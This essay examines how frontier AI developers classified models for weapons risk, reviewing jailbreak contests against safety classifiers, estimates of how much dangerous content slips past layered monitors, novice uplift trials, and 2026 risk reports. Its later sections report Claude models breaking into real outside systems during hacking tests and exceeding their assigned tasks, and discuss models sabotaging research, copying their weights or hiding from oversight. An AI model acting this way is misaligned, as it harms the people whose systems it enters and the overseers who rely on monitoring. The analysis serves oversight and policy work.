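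The best evidence for this design came from a public contest on an earlier version, which guarded information about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, taking 50 hours on average and at least 33 hours each. The deployed classifiers are smaller, and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer innocent requests, so it warned that they might be easier to get past. In automated tests, the deployed version blocked 99.7% of 10,000 harmful biology prompts disguised in various ways, but the company already knew those disguises.

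Anthropic relies on fixing vulnerabilities after people find them. When it trained a classifier on artificial variations of past attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, though deploying it could take days. The change also raised the share of harmless biology questions that the system blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced science questions.

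Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needs help on 30 separate days and can get it on one day in ten would need about 300 days, and would risk detection throughout. An attacker who can save up questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak works would need less time. Anthropic said it was not confident about how likely this is, but it thought that an attacker working over months would gain far more from continuing advice than from a single day of answers.

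For security, an employee who wants access to the weights must now log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software. These measures are meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They are not meant to stop state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups of similar skill, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who already have access to the systems that handle the weights or can ask for it. Anthropic excluded the state hackers and the strongest groups because it expects the model to add little to what they can already do.

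The protections had other gaps at release. The classifiers covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic believed made up most of the risk. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the launch, points out that the jailbreaks outsiders demonstrated in the first days concerned chemical weapons, so they had not tested the strongest protections.

The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The company interpreted this to mean that it had to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that a stricter reading could require it to cover unlikely paths too, or to block the likely ones completely. It rejected that reading because it would entail "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose drawbacks outweighed their benefits. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was once more judging its own compliance.

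Anthropic listed better classifiers, extra filters, larger bounties and repairs to its infrastructure as its responses if jailbreaks became too common. It did not list withdrawal, although the policy in force at the time provided for it when interim measures failed. The report mentions "costly remediations" but does not specify them.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High.

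OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains the classification by OpenAI's belief that enough small improvements would bring a model to High. Earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and the new one was slightly better. This reasoning is a sensible way to avoid the common mistake of comparing each model only with the last one and never finding a change big enough to act on.

OpenAI's tests were no more decisive than Anthropic's. The model was better than the company's earlier models at repairing faulty laboratory procedures, but it scored below the median scientist's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that it performed about as well as o3, OpenAI's previous top model, except on tasks that required searching many sources. On ten questions that depended on deep literature searches, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio also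 found it more accurate than earlier models at identifying ways to do the most harm with the least effort.

Seven experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, mainly for graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. But it got details wrong, and these errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a persistent novice with resources.

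OpenAI's safeguards resemble Anthropic's, with an extra layer. The company trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, usable advice on biology that could be used for good or harm. Across all traffic, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether an answer is safe to show. OpenAI bans users who try to make a biological threat, may report extreme cases to the police, and was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

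The published figures allow a rough estimate of the leak. On hard prompts written by biologists, the model alone gave an unsafe answer about 12% of the time. The first classifier caught 96% of biology conversations in a test that resembled ordinary traffic, and the second caught 84% of dangerous content in a difficult test set. Together they would catch 0.96 × 0.84, or about 81%, and miss 19%. If the layers failed independently,

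0.12 × 0.19 ≈ 0.023,

so about 2% of such prompts would get through. The real figure could be much higher for a skilled attacker, because a disguise that fools the model may well fool its monitors too. It could also be lower, since OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for two of the three tests, and an attacker who keeps trying risks a ban. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested the product for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses that got past some of the layers but not all of them.

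OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It judged the risk "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks are hard to find and because it expected to notice and fix any that became public. The system card does not discuss taking the product down if that expectation proves wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It again chose the High classification for the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, and again lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability, and the company applied the safeguards primarily to prepare its organisation for later, stronger versions. SecureBio found the model broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier without the High classification. Any case for withdrawing GPT-5 because of its label would therefore apply equally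 to o3.

This was also the first time OpenAI sold a High model through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. A dangerous user may be a customer of one of those companies, whom OpenAI can't see. OpenAI therefore introduced a tag that lets developers tell their users apart, so that it can block one user without cutting off the rest. It may also hold back answers to a flagged user until its monitor has checked them, or end a developer's access altogether. Withdrawing access from one user or developer at a time is probably much more useful against a known attacker than shutting the model down.

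### Gemini 2.5 and gpt-oss

Google reported milder findings in 2025. Its framework sets an early-warning level below each capability threshold to give the company time to prepare. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the threshold. The model had more knowledge of biology than its predecessors but did not consistently help with the hardest stages of making a biological weapon. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, also reached the early-warning level for CBRN weapons. Google released it to paying subscribers with additional safeguards.

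Epoch AI counted ten kinds of biological test for Anthropic's Opus 4, five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found none published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It considered o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4 overall, but outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's tests. A model without an alarming classification may therefore be just as dangerous as a model with one. Withdrawing Opus 4 in May 2025 would have penalized the developer that tested most, and an attacker could have switched to a model the public knew less about.

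OpenAI faced a difficult release decision with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published on 5 August 2025. The classifiers and account bans that protected ChatGPT agent could not protect these models. According to a footnote in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the tests it requires may be "difficult or impossible" to pass for released weights.

OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, before attackers could do the same. For biology, they let it browse the web and rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating threats. For hacking, they trained it on security competitions. The retrained model still performed worse than o3 and did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also examined whether the release would give attackers something new, and found that existing open-weight models already came close to the retrained model on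 most of the biology tests.

This is the right kind of test for a release that no one can undo, and more than most publishers of open weights had done. But the case for release still rests on the model lacking dangerous capability, and the margin was narrow. The retrained model fell short of o3, which was itself close to OpenAI's High capability threshold. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI applied its full safeguards to GPT-5, which SecureBio rated about equal to o3 in biology. A modest advance in retraining methods could close the gap, and copies of gpt-oss would still be in circulation. The finding about rival open models makes the decision easier to defend, since withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little.

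### From inability to safeguards

For Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, developers no longer based their argument for safety on the models being unable to help a novice. They said they couldn't be sure the models lacked that ability, but that safeguards would stop users from getting the help.

A sound argument that a model is acceptable because it lacks dangerous abilities holds until someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities, and it also covers stolen copies. An argument based on safeguards has to be rechecked regularly, because it depends on classifiers continuing to work, staff patching new jailbreaks, and nobody copying the weights. If the classifiers fail, the model may no longer be acceptable, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Anthropic accepted this in principle, promising to reassess the whole argument at least once a year and to take corrective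 action within 30 days of learning that a key assumption had changed. Thirty days is a long time if a universal jailbreak is circulating, though the company expected to patch most of those within ten days.

The shift made withdrawal a real possibility for the first time, because developers now relied on protections that could fail. But the classifications themselves did not make withdrawal the right response. In each case the developer had not shown that its model gave serious uplift, had added protections that ordinary users would seldom notice, and had competitors with models of similar strength.

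### Had Anthropic weakened its commitments?

When safety depends on what a company keeps doing, its record of keeping promises is part of the evidence. Critics including Garrison Lovely argued that Anthropic's record was already getting worse. Anthropic's 2023 policy had committed it to defining its ASL-4 evaluations, including warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. This was meant to make the company decide what would alarm it before it had a valuable product to protect. The critics said Anthropic had dropped this commitment without drawing attention to the change.

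A member of Anthropic's staff called the charge false, saying that the current policy states the ASL-4 thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. The staff member added that the company had tested Opus 4 against both before release and found it below them, and that the system card describes the tests. The critics replied that the promise had been about evaluations, which measure whether a model has reached a level of danger, and that a threshold only describes that level.

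The critics have the better case on the wording. Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 threats as "still preliminary", and one of its ASL-4 biology tests had no clear pass mark, so the company did not treat it as strong evidence either way. The lapse probably did little practical harm in May 2025, though it would matter more for a model closer to ASL-4. Opus 4 did poorly enough on the harder tasks that Anthropic could place it far below ASL-4 without a precise threshold.

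Critics also objected to a change in the security requirements. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, and removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 standard. Employees with access to the weights are among the people best placed to steal them. To critics, Anthropic seemed to have weakened the standard just in time to meet it. Anthropic said it would keep strengthening its defences against insiders as it prepared for higher safety levels.

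### The classifications side by side

| Model | Date | Developer's finding | Response | Was withdrawal considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | "Low" for biological threats | Release | The question did not arise |
| o1 | December 2024 | "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" | Release at "medium" | The question did not arise |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds" | Release under ASL-2 | The question did not arise |
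| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Early warning reached for cyberattacks, threshold not reached | Release, with work on safeguards speeded up | No public sign of it |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Release under ASL-3 | Not among the listed responses, but the policy provided for it if protections fell short |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | "has not improved enough in the relevant capabilities" | Release under ASL-2 | The question did not arise |
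| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | "we do not have definitive evidence" of meaningful help to a novice | Release as High, with safeguards | Not discussed |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Early warning reached for CBRN weapons | Release to subscribers with added safeguards | No public sign of it |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Below High even after malicious retraining | Release of the weights | Impossible after release |
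| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 7 August 2025 | "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability" | Release as High, with safeguards | Not discussed |

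## Controlled trials of whether models help novices make weapons

In 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI showed that its model gave novices serious uplift. The most direct way to test for uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Experts then score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because the groups are assigned at random, the model is the most likely cause of any large difference between them.

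Most of the tests that developers ran in 2025 involved only a model answering questions. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Epoch AI found that models quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, so those tests can no longer show that a model is harmless. But a high score doesn't show whether a novice would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer, or do better with the model than with a search engine. Trials make the comparison that any claim of uplift needs, between novices with a model and novices with only the internet.

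Trials are also slow and rare. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a July 2025 survey of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. OpenAI published one the same month.

### Trials on paper

To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The group with only the internet averaged 25% (±13 points), the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11), and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13). The versions of Claude used in the trial had no safeguards.

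Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of the scores, which was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. By its own analysis, risk remained acceptable at ratios up to 2.8, and ratios of 5 or more added significant risk. The groups were too small to show whether Opus 4's true ratio was above or below 2.8. A rough interval for that ratio is 1.4 to 4.4 if the margins are 95% confidence intervals, or about 1.7 to 3.6 if they describe the spread among participants.

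The upper limit also could not have been reached, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect scores for everyone who had Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4. A ratio depends heavily on the comparison group's score, which makes it an awkward basis for a fixed limit.

The gain in planning looks real. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that a similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. But every participant in the Opus 4 trial still made critical errors in their plans.

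OpenAI instead tested what novices could get out of ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. It used contractors with backgrounds in engineering or sciences other than biology and asked them to spend at least a day getting used to the product. Each then took two one-hour quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a known biological agent. They could use ChatGPT agent for one quiz and only search engines and similar resources for the other. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from OpenAI's published margins.

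| Quiz | Average without ChatGPT agent | Average with ChatGPT agent | Difference (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Second agent | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

OpenAI concluded that the product "did not have a large effect". The company had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and its statistical tests checked only whether the effect was bigger than that. The resulting p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 suggest that any uplift was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations, but they don't show that there was none. A gain of ten points on the first quiz would fit the data.

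Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trial and so measured the model's capability. OpenAI left them on, so a participant may have scored badly because the product refused to answer, and the results give little evidence of what the model could do for someone with a jailbreak. OpenAI's trial is more relevant to residual risk, but a one-hour test differs greatly from a real attack, which OpenAI says would take weeks or months.

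*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, did the longer coding tasks, mostly one each. Participants with model access could combine several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

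Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat the average expert on three of the four collections that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The only collection that showed no gain was a long virology design task, on which people scored 53% with models and 58% without. Everyone who worked on it was given the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models helped less because nobody had to search for the method. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

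They report that almost 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the questions were stand-ins for dangerous work, and a developer that chooses to block only a narrow class of requests may not have meant to block these questions.

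### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether models help novices. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

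Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

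The researchers announced in advance that they would judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The secondary results, however, tend to favor the group with models. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth), 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates falls just short of statistical significance overall, but is significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely,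 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend. That seems fair, but the researchers devised the pooled analysis afterwards, and someone who looks at enough secondary measures will usually find one that favours the model. The step-by-step results are more persuasive because they are in the same direction across different tasks.

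### What a trial of 153 people can miss

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Because so few people completed those tasks, it had much less power.

Suppose that models really do double the odds of finishing. In the internet group five people finished and 71 did not, so the odds were 5 to 71. Doubled, they become 10 to 71, and the share who finish is

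10 / (10 + 71) = 12.3%,

or nine or ten of the 77 people with models. That would be an important finding about the danger of the models. Yet under the statistical test that the researchers used, the model group needed at least 13 finishers to beat the internet group's five significantly. Even 12 would have given a p-value of 0.064, above the usual limit of 0.05.

The table combines this arithmetic with the power that Hong and colleagues calculated from the internet group's actual success rate.

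| True effect of models on the odds of finishing | Share who finish with a model | Expected finishers out of 77 | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 5 | Below 5% |
| Doubled | 12.3% | 9 or 10 | 36% |
| Tripled | 17.4% | 13 | 73% |

If models doubled the odds of success, a trial like this one would show no significant difference about two times in three, meaning that its data wouldn't clearly distinguish the effect from chance. If models tripled the odds, that would still happen about one time in four. The data from this trial are consistent with anything from a considerable reduction in the success rate to somewhat more than a doubling.

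The trial did show that very large effects are unlikely. The top of the confidence interval is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%, far below the 40% that the researchers had expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the effect, predicting in a companion survey that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. The co-author writing for METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

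Much smaller effects can still matter for policy. In the earlier invented example weighing withdrawal, unguarded help that raised each attacker's chance of success by one percentage point led to one more attack every five years. A trial would need about 11,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%. Nobody is likely to run a trial that large, so for effects of this size developers and governments will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how far novices get through each task.

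### Why better plans did not bring laboratory success

The paper trials and the laboratory trial used models of about the same age, so differences between the models probably don't explain the gap in results. The scoring explains part of it, because graders give a plan credit for each good step, whereas laboratory work succeeds only if every essential step does. If a procedure needs ten correct steps and a model helps a novice get eight right instead of four, the score doubles but the procedure still fails. Every plan in Anthropic's trial contained critical errors, which fits this explanation.

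Manual skill also matters. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Handling cells is probably easier to learn from video than from text. How much manual skill holds novices back depends on the task, though. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people using basic protocols. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. In the larger trial, too, more people managed cell culture without a model than the researchers had expected, while very few managed the harder tasks.

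Models also gave wrong advice that novices could not recognise as wrong, though an expert might have. When helping with DNA assembly, they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to request the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group came to see models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

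The companies' thresholds concern help with actually making or using a weapon, which is closer to laboratory success than to a good plan. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies for real scenarios, but applied a similar limit to these trials as a precaution.

Even so, a failed laboratory trial would not by itself put a model below either threshold. Both thresholds are defined in terms of help, and a novice who gets further than before has been helped even if the work fails. The trial also left out large parts of what the thresholds cover, such as obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and using the weapon. For the models of mid-2025, the trials show uplift in planning but leave uplift in practical work unproven. They therefore did not establish serious uplift, the first condition for withdrawal, even when researchers had removed the safeguards.

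### Do the trials understate or overstate the danger?

People who think the trials understate the danger first point out that the novices in the laboratory used models released by August 2025, and that developers have since released several stronger generations. Participants had four hours of training in using a model, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. Participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months or use software that others had built around the model.

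Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence that people do not use models as effectively as they could. On most of their problem sets, the best model working alone outscored novices who had models to help them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. Better technique could therefore raise the uplift without any change in the models. But in the laboratory, people who used models more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at cell culture, so practice alone may not close the gap.

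A trial also measures the average effect on its volunteers, but someone who attempts an attack may be unusually persistent or already have some training. A small average effect could hide a large effect on a few capable people. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences in cell culture, for instance by prior biology experience and reasoning ability. They found none, though the groups were small for that purpose.

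The trials may instead overstate the danger, because they made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of suitable materials, and simplified some tasks. Their participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project or hide from the police. A model may help less with some of the obstacles that the trial removed. The comparison may also have favoured the models. Neither group could ask another person for help by email or in a forum, so the internet group had less to draw on than a real novice would. Paper trials can also overstate the danger, because a participant can copy out a fluent answer without being able to carry it out.

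The co-author writing for METR says that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real effects. That is right for the trials as a group, but the objections apply more to some questions than to others. The trials omit obstacles that a real attempt would face, which is a good reason to doubt that a novice with a 2025 model could complete a weapon, but a poor reason to think that a later model adds as little as its predecessors did.

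Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a trial of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons, so they were not novices. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would guarantee failure.

The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and the 10 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as the threshold for a notable capability. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two fatal errors. In five runs without a human, the model averaged 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little to what it could write alone.

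The groups were again small. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people who later used its successor, but the Opus 4.5 users had an extra day. In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to work.

If trained biologists with this model cannot write a sound protocol, most novices probably cannot either. But errors have been decreasing, and the study did not test how the model would help a novice with lab work. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether the model passes CB-1, its current threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but applied the stronger protections anyway.

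New models appear faster than researchers can finish a laboratory trial. Four came out while Hong and colleagues' participants were at work. The METR author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to interpret the quicker tests that developers run before each release. A model may then be in use for months before anyone knows how much it helps a novice. The author considers that tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. A developer can do that, or withdraw the model, only if it controls access, so the result would come too late for an open-weight model.

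## Developers' overall risk ratings in 2026 and the outside reviews of them

Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview had passed the CB-1 threshold, and it protected the model as if it had. By September 2026 it treated several models this way, including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. When all of a company's leading models count as past a threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes the ones that are dangerous in practice. The developer then has to judge how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, and in 2026 Anthropic began publishing that judgement for all its models together.

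Anthropic piloted its risk reporting on a single threat. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the models then deployed might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". The Risk Report of February 2026 covered four threats and, in Anthropic's words, its "activities as a whole". A second report, published on 14 August, described the company's models as of 15 July.

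| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (February's report called it sabotage) | Very low but not negligible | Low | Claude models had broken into real systems during tests |
| Automated research | Very low | Low | AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its clearest tests had stopped registering progress |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, with February's rating corrected too | Anthropic found that some traffic had run without classifiers |
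| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low | Anthropic reworded the threshold |

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity side, describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low". February's own table has "very low", so three of the four ratings went up.

In February Anthropic also concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because that work kept the company in a position to do useful things such as inform the public about AI. This is an argument for Anthropic staying in business, but it gives little reason to keep any particular model in service, since the company could withdraw one model and still do most of those things.

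### Why the misalignment rating rose

A model is misaligned, roughly speaking, when it pursues goals that a reasonable person who understood the situation would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic is concerned about eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly sabotage safety research, plant flaws in code for later models to exploit, or copy its weights to computers outside the company's control.

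In August Anthropic divided the misalignment that might lead down these paths into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic has seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but it expects little catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment. It considers severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and claims only that the company would be "somewhat likely" to limit the damage if such misalignment existed. It is less confident about misalignment confined to particular circumstances, because tests are more likely to miss it.

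Much of this depends on one further claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving traces. If that is wrong, a lack of evidence for misalignment is no longer reassuring, and several factors in the formula rise at once. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing. Such a model would cause a catastrophe in a given year with a chance of 1% if nobody intervened, and 40% of the time nobody does. The yearly risk is

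0.01 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.00004,

or 1 in 25,000. If the model is good at hiding, though, severe misalignment could easily have gone unnoticed, so raise its chance to 20% and the chance that nobody intervenes to 90%. The risk becomes 0.0018. Someone who sees a 10% chance that models can hide this well should use the weighted average,

0.9 × 0.00004 + 0.1 × 0.0018 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 4,600. More than four-fifths of that comes from the one-in-ten possibility that the central claim is false. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail with it.

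Anthropic thought its arguments still supported "very low" for the eight paths, but chose "low" because it had become less sure of those arguments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and points out that Anthropic had little choice, because it separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one part.

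The doubt came from what models had done in hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth in August, but that incident had happened in January, before the first Risk Report came out. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

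The August report also came out too early to cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what it had been asked to do in nine of 43 runs of that test, affecting real people and organisations.

Mowshowitz thinks these cases undermine Anthropic's argument about monitoring. The company reasons that a model trying to cause serious harm would need many attempts, some of which would be monitored, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. But nobody at Anthropic noticed real break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search of old records. The objection is strong. The wider search offers some reassurance about how often such incidents happen, but little evidence of how quickly anyone would notice them.

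In its first public explanation, a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

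Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use of its models unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, where models have access to research code and to the training of their successors. In February it wrote that sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, depending on the models' goals and on how closely the company monitored them. By the summer Claude was writing most of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Withdrawing a model from the public would leave this internal use in place, so limits on what the model may do inside the company would address the danger more directly.

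### Automated research

The threat is that AI speeds up research, especially research on AI, enough to upset the balance of power between nations or leave people unable to keep control. In February, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" such work. By August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

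Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with research done without AI. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the company would be moving today without its models. Tests also provide little help. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks.

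A "low" rating on this evidence is a judgement about what models still do badly, and it could quickly become outdated. Withdrawal would again do little to reduce the risk, because Anthropic's own researchers would still have the model. Its main effect would be to slow other AI developers somewhat, since they also use Claude and would lose access.

### Known and novel weapons

February's rating for known weapons depended heavily on classifiers, unlike the ratings for the other threats. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the biology classifiers had been missing from its contractors' conversations with Claude for eleven months. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and also corrected the February rating.

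Anthropic's rating had been too favourable for months because the company was wrong about where its safeguards were running. The models themselves had not changed. The company deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but outsiders had no way to find it, and METR's published reviews of the Risk Reports covered misalignment and automated research, not weapons. The remedy was a restriction rather than a withdrawal, since Anthropic could switch on the classifiers for contractors without taking anything away from ordinary users.

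The change in the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, is harder to defend. The threshold concerns teams with moderate resources, perhaps including experts, making a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Until 2026 a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" such teams. Now the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models do not meet the new definition but may give these teams significant uplift. On a plain reading, that uplift may have been enough to cross the old threshold.

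There is a reasonable case for the new wording. A model that summarises papers well helps any team of scientists, so "significantly help" could come to cover every good model and fail to distinguish the dangerous ones. If such projects usually fail because they lack a few rare specialists, it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace them. Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might instead let five people do the work of fifty without replacing any specialists.

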